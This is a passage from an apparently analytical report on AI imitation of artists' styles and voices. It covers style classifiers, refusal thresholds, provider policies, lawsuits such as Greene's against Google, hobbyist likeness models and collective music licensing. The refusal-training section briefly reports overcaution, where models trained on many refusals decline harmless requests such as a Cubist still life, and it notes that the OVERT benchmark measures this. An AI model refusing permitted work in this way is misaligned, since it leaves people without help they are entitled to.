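A harder problem is that some artists' works look more like a rival's than like each other. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) tested CSD on 1,645 works by 89 artists and found that this was true of 20 of the artists. One was Isaac Levitan, a nineteenth-century Russian landscape painter. Two Levitan paintings typically scored 0.289 for similarity, while a Levitan and a forest scene by Ivan Shishkin typically scored 0.319. CSD scored two works by one artist above two works by different artists 89 percent of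 the time for random pairs, but only 71 percent of the time when the different artists were close rivals.

The same confusion affects generated pictures. Frochte asked four recent image models, including FLUX 3 and Nano Banana 2, to imitate eight of the artists. The intended artist scored highest for 88 of 95 pictures imitating the four artists without a close rival, but for only 1 of 92 imitating the four who had a close rival. Of the 24 Levitan imitations, 19 scored highest as Shishkins.

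If both painters were alive, and Levitan had sold a style licence while Shishkin had refused, a service that relied on these scores would refuse most of the pictures Levitan's customers had paid for. If both had sold licences and the service used the scores to divide the fees, it would send most of Levitan's money to Shishkin.

These errors become more common as a registry grows, because each new artist may be a rival to one already in it. In one collection of paintings, Frochte found a rival this close for 4.7 percent of artists when comparing 32 of them, and for 14.8 percent when comparing all 128. In a collection of 1,639 artists, the figure was 39.4 percent.

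The score can also reflect technique rather than an artist's style. All the works by Francisco Goya in the 89-artist collection were etchings. When Frochte asked three image models for etchings of the same subjects without mentioning Goya, all 18 pictures scored highest as Goyas. An etcher who refused to be imitated might therefore stop customers from making etchings that take nothing from the etcher's work.

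Frochte's corrections together raised the 89 percent to 91. One lowers a score if the pictures resemble many others, and another gives the encoder a larger version of each picture. Even after the first correction, the program didn't attribute the Levitan imitations to Levitan. Three other encoders had similar trouble separating artists from the same tradition. Developers now train on more data. *MegaStyle* (2026), for example, describes an encoder trained on 1.4 million images in 170,000 styles. But more data can't settle cases in which two people painted alike.

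Styles are much easier to recognise when the list is short and each look is distinctive. In *Film Look Transfer* (2026), a simple classifier using CSD vectors matched 98.7 percent of real frames to the right film, compared with 3.3 percent for guessing, which implies about 30 films. A service could probably protect 30 film studios with a program like this, but it can't yet promise the same to every illustrator. The tests provide the least evidence about living illustrators. Frochte's collection leaves out most contemporary digital illustrators because their work is under copyright and the free image library it draws on doesn't carry it.

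### Music and prose

*Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) examined the part of a music model that processes lyrics, using 2,000 songs by 100 artists in five genres. The researchers could identify the artist from that part's internal numbers, even though the model never received the artist's name. This suggests that a prompt can point to an artist without naming one, though it doesn't establish that the resulting song sounds like the artist.

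Yu and Liu (*TrueMuse*, 2026) fine-tuned music models on three or six clips by each of 50 musicians, so they knew which recordings each output was based on. Programs that compare vectors representing the sound couldn't reliably trace the outputs back to those clips. One reason may be that musical similarity combines melody, harmony, rhythm and timbre, and two songs can match on one and differ on the rest. According to *ARIA* (2026), some attribution methods return nearly the same ranking of songs for every query.

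In prose, encoders are good at recognising who wrote a text. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used one that scored two product reviews by the same person as more alike than two by different people 96 percent of the time. They counted two reviews as a match if their score passed the threshold that best separated the two groups. They then gave six language models three reviews by each of 100 people with consistent styles and asked for a new one. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the original author 32.5 percent of the time, and no other model did so more than 2.5 percent of the time. Gemini did well largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences it had been shown, compared with 58 between the reviewers' own texts.

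Zeng and Nini (2026) got a similar result with an older model, GPT-4o. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, they asked it to rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of private individuals, and the imitations failed to fool six verification methods. Some methods rejected the imitations more accurately than they rejected texts by other real people, partly because the model used a more varied vocabulary.

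This helps a court that has to decide who wrote an email, but not a service that wants to block imitations. A verification program tests whether the writer produced the text, so it would class a convincing imitation as somebody else's work and let it through. Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which human readers failed to spot such imitations, and readers' impressions matter more than the program's result to a novelist who licenses their style.

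### Where to set the threshold

Even an accurate classifier will refuse many innocent requests if few customers want an unlicensed style. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, seek the style of an artist who hasn't agreed. The classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990,000. The service then stops 9,000 imitations, misses 1,000 and wrongly refuses 49,500 requests. Only about 15 percent of its 58,500 refusals are correct, although the classifier is right about 95 percent of all requests.

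The service can raise the threshold to refuse only close matches, or lower it to refuse looser ones too. The table uses invented rates to show how the numbers might change, but a service faces a similar choice with any classifier that makes mistakes.

| Threshold | Imitations caught | Other requests flagged | Imitations missed | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
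| Low | 98% | 15% | 200 | 148,500 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 4,000 | 4,950 | 55% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high spares 44,550 customers a wrong refusal but lets through 3,000 more imitations, about one for every 15 customers spared. Wrong refusals harm customers and the company, while missed imitations harm artists. A company will therefore tend to choose a high threshold unless a law or contract makes it pay for missed imitations. A strict reading of the opt-in norm would require a low threshold.

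The share of refusals that are correct also depends on how often customers request an unlicensed style. If 10 percent of requests were for one, about two-thirds of the same classifier's refusals at the middle threshold would be correct. Demand at that level is plausible on some services. Su and colleagues looked at 10,000 prompts from users of the image generator Midjourney and found that about a quarter named at least one artist, though many of the commonly named artists are long dead.

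A service could reduce wrong refusals by running the classifier only on requests that are suspicious for some other reason, such as an uploaded drawing or a detailed description of a style. Suppose it checks 100,000 such requests, and they include 9,000 of the 10,000 imitations. At the middle threshold it would catch 8,100 and wrongly refuse 4,550, so 64 percent of its refusals would be right. It would miss 1,900 imitations instead of 1,000, which seems acceptable in exchange for about 45,000 fewer wrong refusals.

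When a picture is flagged, the provider could also generate a new one or offer the customer a licensed artist before refusing. Human review would be expensive. At one minute per picture, checking 58,500 flagged pictures a day would take 975 hours, or about 122 people working eight-hour shifts.

### Prompt filters and refusal training

Stopping a request before generating anything saves computing power. A prompt filter compares the request with a list of blocked names. Staff can inspect the list and change it as soon as an artist grants or withdraws permission. But a simple filter misses nicknames and misspellings, and it blocks some innocent requests. A filter for the musician Drake might refuse a request for a song about a drake on a pond.

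Refusal training changes the model that reads the request, which in a chat service is usually a language model that passes instructions to an image generator. Developers write example requests the model should decline, such as a poster in the style of a named living illustrator, and pair each with a polite refusal. They add similar requests it should fulfil, such as a poster in the style of Monet. They then fine-tune the model on both sets until it reliably gives the intended response. A model trained this way can also decline requests that no list covers, such as one for pictures by "that British street artist who stencils rats".

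The trained model contains no list that staff could check. If a singer who had refused imitation later allowed it, the developer would have to retrain the model or override the refusal with new instructions. The model also has little basis for refusing a name that rarely appeared in its training data, because it can't distinguish a living illustrator's name from a dead one's or an invented one. Too many examples of refusal can also make a model decline harmless requests, such as an art teacher's request for a Cubist still life. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image models, measures this fault.

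For opt-in licensing, refusal training is probably best used to teach a model to recognise from a request's wording that it refers to a real artist. The model can then leave the decision to a registry, which can hold permissions that change from week to week.

Some developers try to make refusals unnecessary by keeping styles out of the model. They can leave art out of the training data, as in the Opt-In Art experiment. Removing a style from a trained model has proved unreliable, and removed concepts can return after ordinary fine-tuning, according to *SPQR* (2025).

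### What providers refuse

Providers' published rules on style mostly depend on names. When the online art community DeviantArt launched its image generator DreamUp in 2022, artists could fill in a form to block their name, aliases and titles of their works as prompts. According to *Creatives Fight Back*, users could also report pictures that seemed to imitate an artist, and DeviantArt would ask the artist to judge unclear cases. The scheme was opt-out, but it covered any artist who filled in the form, however obscure. Asking the artist was also a sensible way to handle the cases that are hardest for software to judge.

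OpenAI set a different rule when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, saying the service would refuse to imitate individual living artists but would allow the broader styles of studios. The rule appeared while users were turning their photographs into Studio Ghibli scenes. Much of the Ghibli look comes from the studio's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was then 84. The rule barred requests for Miyazaki's style but allowed requests for Ghibli's, even though users making either request wanted much the same picture.

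OpenAI's distinction has some logic. Many people create a studio's style, so no single artist can consent to its use, and imitating a dead painter takes no commissions from that painter. But a studio's management can grant or refuse licences for its films, and could do the same for its style if the law or the provider allowed it. The exemption is also not technically necessary, because studios are few and many have a distinctive look, so a classifier would probably recognise their styles more reliably than those of individual illustrators.

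In its video app Sora, OpenAI blocked attempts to generate music imitating living artists or existing works, using systems meant to detect such prompts. It also accepted takedown requests from creators who thought a video infringed their work. In September 2026, the chief product officer of the music service Suno told Axios that the service still blocks direct prompts for a song in the likeness of a known artist or song (Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*).

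The words "direct" and "known" both limit Suno's rule. A customer who describes a singer's breathy delivery and sparse bass hasn't named anyone, and Suno also accepts audio, pictures and video as inputs. Nagarajan and Dong (2025) conclude in *The Name-Free Gap* that restricting artists' names may not fully prevent imitation of their style. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians have sued Suno for allegedly exploiting artists' identities without consent, which Suno denies.

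These rules block imitation on an artist's behalf but give the artist no way to permit it. ChatGPT refuses requests for a living painter's style whether the painter objects or would gladly sell a licence. Suno plans products that artists can choose to join for pay, which would bring it closer to opt-in licensing.

### Famous and obscure artists

Rules about names work best for famous artists. Staff will think to put a famous singer on a blocked list, the model will have seen the singer's name often enough to learn to refuse it, and customers who want the style will probably type the name. An illustrator with a few hundred followers is unlikely to be on any list. Typing that illustrator's name probably wouldn't produce a good imitation, so a customer who wants one will upload drawings or use an adapter, and a filter that looks for names won't detect the request.

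Names in prompts may come to matter less for famous artists too. Su and colleagues found that in two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, an artist's name often had little or no effect on the picture, even in a short prompt. They suspect that the developers had filtered the training data, and think users may still get the style by describing it. As more developers filter their data, a rule against typing names will stop fewer imitations.

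A classifier doesn't need the customer to name an artist, but it needs examples of the artist's work. Frochte compared 89 artists using ten works each and found that the score couldn't distinguish between a fifth and a quarter of them from at least one other artist. The share fell with more works per artist. An illustrator early in their career may not have published ten finished drawings. The classifier may also attribute imitations of an obscure artist to a famous one who paints in a similar style.

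Obscure artists might do better with a complaints procedure like DeviantArt's, backed by a classifier that looks at many pictures together. Moayeri and colleagues' voting results suggest that twenty suspicious pictures from one account are much stronger evidence than a single picture. The service could then block the account or the uploaded drawings without deciding who owns the style. But the artist has to find the pictures first, and a customer who uses them in a private presentation or a printed brochure may never put them online.

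## How copying reaches people who did not consent

Even if a service gets permission for every likeness it sells and refuses all other requests, people who never agreed may still be imitated. A customer can train a model on a few pictures to copy a person's style, or a company can hire someone who sounds like that person. Hobbyists can also use free software to train models of anyone and share them without checking a registry.

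### An image model trained without art

Many artists hope that keeping their work out of the training data will stop a model from imitating them. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Opt-In Art* by training an image model on almost no art, then checking whether it could learn a painter's style from a few examples.

The team began with a large collection of captioned photographs, some of which showed art by accident, such as a tapestry on a wall or a logo on a building. The researchers removed photographs whose captions mentioned art, then used software to remove any that closely matched art-related terms. About a fifth of the collection was discarded, leaving 9.11 million photographs. They checked 10,000 pictures by hand before and after filtering. The number showing art fell from 315 to about 70, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, with no paintings. A sample that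 size could still miss up to about 2,700 paintings in the full set, but a model would learn little about any one painter from so few. By comparison, the team estimated that a third of the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a popular model from 2022, contain art, which is more than 191 million pictures.

The researchers trained the image-making parts of the model from scratch on the filtered photographs. They used a language model trained only on text to process prompts, because the usual kind is trained on captioned pictures and might already associate "Cubism" with a certain look.

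They then trained a separate adapter for each of 17 artists with distinctive styles, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, about 22 on average. Each painting had a caption describing its subject, followed by a phrase that stood for the artist's style.

Training used two measures of error. For the first, the style loss, the program adds random noise to a painting, and the model with its adapter predicts that noise from the noisy image and the full caption. The style loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, and it falls as the adapter learns what the artist's paintings look like.

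The content loss discourages the adapter from applying Van Gogh's style to every picture. The program removes the style phrase from the caption and runs the same speckled painting through the model twice, with and without the adapter. The content loss is the squared difference between the two predictions, so it is zero if the adapter changes nothing when the style phrase is absent.

The training minimises the style loss plus 50 times the content loss. Suppose the speckle were only two numbers, 0.5 and −0.2, and the model predicted 0.4 and 0. The style loss would be 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If the predictions for the plain caption were (0.30, 0.10) with the adapter and (0.32, 0.10) without it, the content loss would be 0.02² = 0.0004. Multiplied by 50, that adds 0.02, for a total of 0.07. Because of this weight, even a slight change to ordinary pictures raises the total noticeably, so the adapter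 learns to associate the style with the style phrase.

### Where the photograph-only model won and lost

The team generated pictures from 500 prompts in each artist's style and scored them with CSD, Somepalli and colleagues' style encoder. The photograph-only model with its adapters averaged 0.34. Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, averaged 0.22, though it followed the subject of the prompt slightly better. Two genuine paintings by Levitan typically scored only 0.289 in Frochte's tests, so 0.34 is not as low as it looks.

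The researchers also recruited 42 people online, who gave 2,242 usable answers across all the comparisons. Each person saw three works by an artist and chose which of two other pictures better matched the style. 76.2 percent preferred the photograph-only model with its adapter to Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name.

The photograph-only model did worse than Stable Diffusion used with StyleAligned, a method that makes a new picture share visual features with a reference picture during generation. That combination scored 0.47, and raters preferred the photograph-only model to it only 31.5 percent of the time. When the team used StyleAligned with the photograph-only model instead, the score fell to 0.22. Art in the training data therefore helps, at least for methods that rely on what a model has already learned. Ren and colleagues describe their results as "on par" with those of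 models trained on art, which is true of some comparisons but not this one.

The gap was smaller when restyling an existing picture. The photograph-only model did about as well as Stable Diffusion when both used adapters, and StyleAligned with Stable Diffusion was only slightly ahead.

The team also traced which training pictures had contributed most to particular outputs. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five contributors all came from the small set of examples. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, the top contributors were ordinary photographs. A scheme that divided fees according to such traces might pay photographers for an imitation of Matisse.

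### Why the result cuts both ways

The experiment supports opt-in because it weakens the claim that developers need to copy everyone's art to build a model that can make art. A company could train its general model on photographs and use an adapter to add an artist's style only if the artist agrees. If the artist withdrew, the company would only have to delete the adapter. The photograph-only model also took less computing to train, 11,432 hours on a standard AI chip compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

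The same result shows that staying out of the training data gives artists little protection. Even if an illustrator blocks every crawler and every developer respects the block, a customer can still save 20 drawings from the illustrator's website and train an adapter on them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style. Artists who want to prevent imitation need some control over who trains adapters and what services generate, but copyright law rarely gives them that control.

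The study doesn't establish how well this would work for living illustrators. The 17 artists came from an online collection of mostly famous painters, and the team chose paintings by each that were consistent in colour, brushwork and subject. An illustrator whose portfolio ranges from children's books to technical drawings would probably be harder to imitate. The raters weren't art specialists, and the main comparison was with a 2022 model given only the artist's name. Ren and colleagues also accept that their model had learned something about art from photographs, which involve artistic choices such as lighting and framing.

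Some of these limits suggest that the study understates what is possible now. Developers have since built much stronger image models, many of which can imitate an uploaded drawing without the customer having to train an adapter.

### A music model trained on licensed songs

The music service Suno faces a similar question in court. Suno told Axios that it built its v6 models from scratch on licensed music from Warner and data from its own users. It also used what it had learned from earlier models about technique and listeners' preferences.

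Jason Isbell and the other musicians suing Suno say that v6 still imitates them. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that The Chicks and 15 other acts joined the case in November 2026. Suno argues that users, not the company, write the prompts, that it replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that nobody owns a style. On 25 November the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case, but only because the musicians had replaced the complaint it addressed. In *Your voice is not a genre*, The Tokyo Ticker (2026) expects Suno to repeat its arguments.

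Even if Suno licensed every recording, v6 could still sound like musicians who refused. Country singers share influences, accents and session players, so a model trained on those who agreed will learn a lot about those who didn't. Resemblance can also pass from one model to the next. If listeners preferred an older model's songs because they sounded like a particular singer, a new model trained on those preferences would move towards the same sound. Sony Music and Universal make a related copyright claim in a separate lawsuit, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

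If the musicians' claim is about what Suno generates, licensed training data is not a complete defence. But they should have to show that listeners recognise a particular singer. If a generic country ballad were enough, the first singers to sue would in effect own the genre.

### David Greene and Google's hired actor

A company can also copy someone by using another person's voice. David Greene hosted National Public Radio's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM, its AI research tool, that turns a user's documents into a conversation between two AI podcast hosts. Former colleagues, friends and users began asking Greene whether he had licensed his voice. He hadn't, and in January 2026 he sued Google in California, saying that the default male host sounded like him and had his mannerisms.

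In his *Complaint*, Greene (2026) cites his fame, the closeness of the match, and Google's access to large amounts of radio and podcast audio to infer that Google trained on his broadcasts. He argues that his voice couldn't appear in the output unless it had been in the training data, but a model trained on someone with a similar voice would produce the same resemblance. Vondran (2026), in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, reports that Google maintains it based the host on a professional actor it hired.

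In March Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's claims were really about copying recordings, which only federal copyright law governs. If it had won that argument, Greene might have had no claim over the resemblance, since copyright doesn't stop people from imitating the voice on a recording.

On 23 July, Judge Charles Breyer sent Greene's case against Google back to state court. He reasoned in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that Greene was complaining about what NotebookLM produces, not what Google fed into it. Google had argued that *Midler v. Ford* was different because a human did the imitating. Breyer replied that *Midler* was about imitating voices in general, and that Greene's claims were just like Midler's "but with AI rather than a voice actor". The ruling decided only which court would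 hear the case, but if other judges adopt his reasoning, AI companies will find it harder to defeat complaints about voices by treating them as copyright disputes.

Google then asked the state court to throw out the claims by filing a demurrer, an objection that a complaint wouldn't justify a remedy even if all its facts were true. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge had refused. Ruling on the demurrer didn't require the judge to decide whether Google had copied anyone.

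Greene's prospects depend largely on where the voice came from. If Google trained the host on his broadcasts, he has a strong case. If it hired an actor who was meant to sound like him, the facts are close to those in *Midler*, and he may have to rely on that case rather than the California statute and prove that the imitation was deliberate. If Google chose an actor with a relaxed public-radio manner and nobody had Greene in mind, he probably has no claim, even if the two voices sound the same to people who know him.

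Vondran expects disputes over the actor's identity, the instructions Google gave, and whether developers mentioned Greene or public radio. Google could resolve much of this by producing the audition recordings and the casting brief.

How much Google might owe is also unclear. Greene points to Speechify, a text-to-speech app that has paid Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and the YouTuber MrBeast for AI versions of their voices. But Speechify can advertise those names, while NotebookLM never used Greene's, so a fee for an unnamed voice would presumably be much lower.

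### The Japanese case of a friend's voice

A Tokyo court heard a similar defence this year. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor with a well-known baritone, sued TikTok over an anonymous account that had used an AI voice like his in more than 180 videos about urban legends. According to Anime News Network (2026), TikTok argued that the voice was a "universal male voice" that the account's owner had made by training an AI on a friend's voice, and that the owner had said so on their website.

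In the first ruling of its kind in Japan, the Tokyo District Court held on 30 September 2026 that the law can protect a person's voice. The presiding judge said that using a voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, infringes publicity rights, according to WGAU's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* (2026). Tsuda still lost because the account had already closed, leaving nothing to delete. The Tokyo Ticker reports that the court didn't decide whether the account had infringed Tsuda's own rights, so the friend's-voice defence remains untested.

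The court's test should make that defence hard to use dishonestly. The account was called "Nanami", also the name of one of Tsuda's best-known characters. Even if the owner had recorded a friend, the name encouraged viewers to think of Tsuda, and many commented on the resemblance. The Tokyo Ticker notes that a Japanese actors' union, in its guide to draft government guidance, says a character's name alone can point to a particular actor and that adding the word "unofficial" doesn't solve the problem.

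### What a consenting soundalike is owed

The dispute over OpenAI's Sky voice shows what can happen to a person who did consent. In May 2024 Scarlett Johansson said that Sky sounded "eerily similar" to her. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had posted "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI assistant, on the day the company demonstrated a new version of its voice assistant. The Washington Post then reported that OpenAI had hired the actress behind Sky months before it approached Johansson.

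If that account is right, the actress did everything an opt-in scheme requires. She auditioned, signed a contract and recorded her own voice. OpenAI still dropped the voice because a more famous woman objected, although nobody had found that the actress was imitating her.

A rule based only on resemblance would give famous people a veto over the careers of everyone who sounds like them. The NO FAKES Act comes close to such a rule, because its exemption for coincidental resemblance wouldn't apply when the person they resemble is famous. Companies might therefore not dare to license a replica of an unknown actor's voice if the actor naturally sounds like Scarlett Johansson, even with an honest contract.

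A rule based only on whose voice was used would have the opposite problem, because a company that a star had turned down could audition hundreds of actors and hire the closest match. Midler's principle avoids both problems because it depends on what the company was trying to do. Approaching the star first, giving actors the star's recordings as a guide, or hinting at the star in advertising should count against a company. Altman's post was therefore a mistake, even if the casting was innocent.

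Companies that license voices should keep dated audition recordings and the brief they gave to actors. These records would protect both the company and the actor if a star complained. If the company withdraws a voice even though its records show honest casting, it should pay the actor what the contract would have brought in. Otherwise the actor loses income because of the company's caution. Even with these protections, the actor could lose future work, since other companies may avoid a voice that has already led to a legal dispute.

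If continuing to use a voice after a star objected counted as deliberate imitation, any star could veto a voice just by complaining. It would be fairer for the company to keep the voice but stop any advertising that suggests the star, and perhaps credit the actor by name.

Customers can also find a soundalike themselves by uploading a recording to ElevenLabs, which shows them the most similar voices in its catalogue. This helps a publisher whose narrator has retired halfway through a series. But an advertiser turned down by an actor could upload a clip from one of the actor's films and pick the closest licensed voice. Because this involves no cloning, the advertiser avoids the voice check that ElevenLabs requires for a clone.

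A large voice catalogue is likely to contain a close match for an actor who is not in it. Suppose one voice in 1,000 is similar enough to fool most listeners. A catalogue of 100 voices would usually contain no match for a given actor, while one of 10,000 would contain about ten. The narrators have all agreed to be in the catalogue, and each is entitled to sell their own voice. The customer deliberately chooses the match, so the narrator may not know they were hired as a substitute.

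ElevenLabs could require customers to show that the uploaded voice is theirs or that its owner agrees, as it does for cloning. That would make the search less useful for the publisher, who might have to contact the retired narrator. The company could instead keep a record of each search, which an actor's lawyer could request in a dispute. A record wouldn't stop the advertiser, but it would provide the kind of evidence of intent that Greene has to look for inside Google.

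### Models that hobbyists share

People who share unlicensed models aren't party to any licensing scheme. In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford reported finding almost 35,000 models made to depict identifiable people on two popular websites, Civitai and Hugging Face. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 percent depicted women, and many had descriptions indicating that they were meant for making sexual images. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

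These figures cover the period before Civitai changed its rules, and neither total measures harm directly. One person may download a model several times, and another may use a single copy to make thousands of pictures. The count leaves out models that people trade privately or never share. Making a model took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded copies in an organised effort to save them. The ban made the models harder to find, but Civitai couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

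Artists have the same problem. In 2022 a hobbyist trained a model on 32 pictures by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator who has worked for Disney, and published it online under her name. She hadn't agreed, and she told the writer Andy Baio that she couldn't have given permission for some of the pictures anyway because her clients owned them. Hawkins's team counted models of people, not artists' styles, so its total excludes models like this one. Styles are also harder to count, because a model's title may name a genre, a dead painter or nobody.

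Licensing can draw some users away from these models. An advertising agency that publishes under its own name could lose money in a lawsuit, so it has a reason to pay for an actor's replica. A teenager making a song for friends has little reason to pay unless the licensed version is better or easier to use. Licensing won't work for sexual images, because almost none of the women depicted would sell permission at any price, so the remedy has to be a ban. A 2025 US federal law made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

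The NO FAKES Act's rule against distributing models of particular people should work against a company or a well-known website, but much less well against an anonymous user in another country. It wouldn't cover a hobbyist who trains a model without distributing it, or a model of an illustrator's style.

### Protective software

Some artists alter their pictures before posting them. The best-known tool for this is Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023. It picks a style very different from the artist's, then makes small pixel changes that people barely notice until the numbers an encoder produces for the picture resemble those for a picture in the other style. Someone who trains an adapter on protected charcoal portraits might get a model that produces something closer to abstract painting.

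The Chicago team reported that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92 percent of the time in ordinary conditions. But in 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and similar tools and found that imitators could remove most of the protection with simple steps, such as first enlarging a picture with other AI software. Imitators can also save a picture and wait years for a better way to undo its protection, and a later version of Glaze can't protect copies that people have already saved.

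An illustrator who protects most of their work can still be copied, because an adapter needs only a small number of pictures. Suppose an illustrator has 300 drawings online and protects 90 percent of them. The other 30 are more than the 22 or so that Ren and colleagues used for a typical artist. The unprotected drawings are likely to include older ones on websites the illustrator doesn't control, and a client may post an unprotected copy of new work.

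Glaze can still be worth using, because it is free and discourages people who won't take extra steps to get around it. But it changes only pictures that the artist treats before someone copies them, and a model that learned a style before Glaze existed keeps that style.

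## Collective licensing, from music societies to AI music services

Few artists can afford to pursue every imitator or negotiate with every AI company that wants their work. Songwriters had a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when any café could play their songs without asking. In 1847 the French songwriter Ernest Bourget refused to pay his bill at a Paris café because its musicians were playing his work without paying him. The courts sided with him, and in 1851 French songwriters and publishers founded Sacem, a society that collects fees for all its members. Most countries now have at least one music society, and several of these societies have begun to sell licences to AI companies.

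### How a collective licence works

A songwriter joins a music society and gives it the right to license their songs, usually including ones they haven't written yet. The society sells cafés, radio stations and others a blanket licence, which lets them play anything in its repertoire for one fee. It then estimates how often each song was played, deducts its running costs and divides the rest in proportion.

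Suppose 1,000 cafés each pay €300 a year and the society keeps 10 percent, leaving €270,000. Cafés rarely keep lists of what they play, so the society uses a sample of 50,000 radio plays. A song with 40 of those plays earns 0.08 percent of the money, or €216. A song that accounts for one in 100,000 plays has about a 60 percent chance of being left out of the sample and earning nothing. A full count would be fairer, but it could easily cost more than the cafés pay.

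A recorded song usually involves two copyrights. Songwriters and their publishers own the composition, while a record company often owns the recording. Music societies mainly license compositions. An AI company with a society's licence therefore still needs the record company's permission to train on the recording and, under an opt-in rule, the singer's permission to imitate the voice.

### What each kind of licence does to the right to refuse

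In the United States, ASCAP and BMI sell blanket licences. Songwriters choose whether to join, but members give up most of their say over which customers can use their songs. Under an antitrust settlement that dates from 1941, ASCAP has to license anyone who applies, so a member can't keep their songs out of a particular bar. If ASCAP and the applicant can't agree on a fee, a judge sets it. The societies make an exception for political campaigns. In 2020 BMI told Donald Trump's campaign that its licence no longer covered the Rolling Stones' songs, because the band had objected.

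The Nordic countries went further in the early 1960s, when broadcasters wanted to use music without finding every songwriter. Under an extended collective licence, a society that represents enough people in a field can also license works by people who never joined. Non-members can claim payment, and their works are covered unless they opt out.

Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI on 8 December 2025, as Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*. The licence covers literary works in AI tools that schools, companies and institutions use internally. A Danish author who wants no AI company to use their books has to refuse twice, first by reserving the right to mine them for data under European Union law, and then by opting out of the extended licence. An author who doesn't reserve the right gets no payment. One who reserves it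 but doesn't opt out of the extended licence gets a share of the fees, and the use has to follow fixed terms.

A compulsory licence removes the rights holder's veto. In 1909 the US Congress feared that one maker of piano rolls would buy up the rights to popular songs, so it let anyone record a song once the songwriter had allowed a first recording. The fee stayed at two cents a copy until 1978. This rule lets a band release a cover without asking the songwriter, who can still object to changes in the song's basic melody or character.

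Losing the veto can bring other benefits. American internet radio stations may play recordings under another compulsory licence. The law gives half of the royalties to the owner of the recording, 45 percent to the featured artist and 5 percent to backing musicians and singers. Artists receive their share directly, so it doesn't depend on their contract with a record company.

These rules suit songs better than voices. When a band covers a song, listeners don't assume that the songwriter supports the band's politics, but a voice replica can make a singer appear to endorse a candidate or a casino. Under a compulsory licence, singers couldn't prevent that, and under an extended licence, only those who had heard of the scheme could. Even a voluntary blanket licence would need to exclude whole categories of use, as BMI does for campaigns. The case for a veto is weaker for training on compositions,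 because listeners can't usually tell whose songs a model learned from.

### Sweden and Finland

Sweden's music society, Stim, launched the first collective AI licence for music in September 2025, according to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* by CISAC, the international federation of such societies. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate covers and new songs. According to Stim's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*, the licence is limited to rights holders whom the society has specifically consulted and who own both their compositions and their recordings. It therefore covered much less music than suggested by Desmarais's (2025) report that Stim had signed on behalf of its 100,000 members.

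An AI company pays for training and for the music users generate. It needs a new licence if it retrains the model, according to Stim, so consent to one model doesn't automatically extend to the next. Users may put the songs they generate on streaming platforms, but using them in a large advertising campaign or a film requires a separate agreement. Stim's *License for AI services* doesn't include a price.

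Stim also requires the company to make sure that AI songs don't reduce the royalties of conventional music. That seems hard for one company to do, because streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays. Every play of an AI song therefore leaves less for other songs, unless the platform pays for AI songs separately.

The five Nordic societies adopted joint principles for AI licensing in June 2025, according to Koda's *Nordic music organisations* (2025), but they haven't agreed on one form of consent. Since 1 June 2026, Stim has managed AI rights for all its members except those who opt out. It has promised not to include any song in an AI licence until the creator approves that particular song (Stim, 2026). If a member does nothing, Stim monitors their rights but doesn't include their songs in any AI licence.

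Finland's society, Teosto, instead added AI to the rights it manages from 17 September unless a member objected beforehand (Teosto, 2026). Members can keep an individual song away from AI companies only by withdrawing it from Teosto completely, which means giving up the radio and concert royalties that Teosto collects for it. Adaptation, which includes changing a song's genre or combining it with another, requires members' separate consent. Teosto says it needs this permission to make comprehensive AI agreements, so some of the most valuable uses are still opt-in.

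Teosto will probably have more music to license, and Stim will have better evidence that each songwriter agreed. If defaults matter as much in music licensing as they did in organ donation, few Swedish songs will reach AI companies, and the missing songs will include some whose writers would have been happy to license them.

### GEMA's price and its lawsuits

In September 2024, Germany's music society, GEMA, introduced a licensing model with a published price. A generative AI service pays 30 percent of its net income, with a minimum that depends on how much music it generates. GEMA also wants a share of what AI songs earn later, for instance as background music, at least equal to what human songs would earn. Under GEMA's *Two components*, the charge applies to any service in the German market, wherever the company trained its model.

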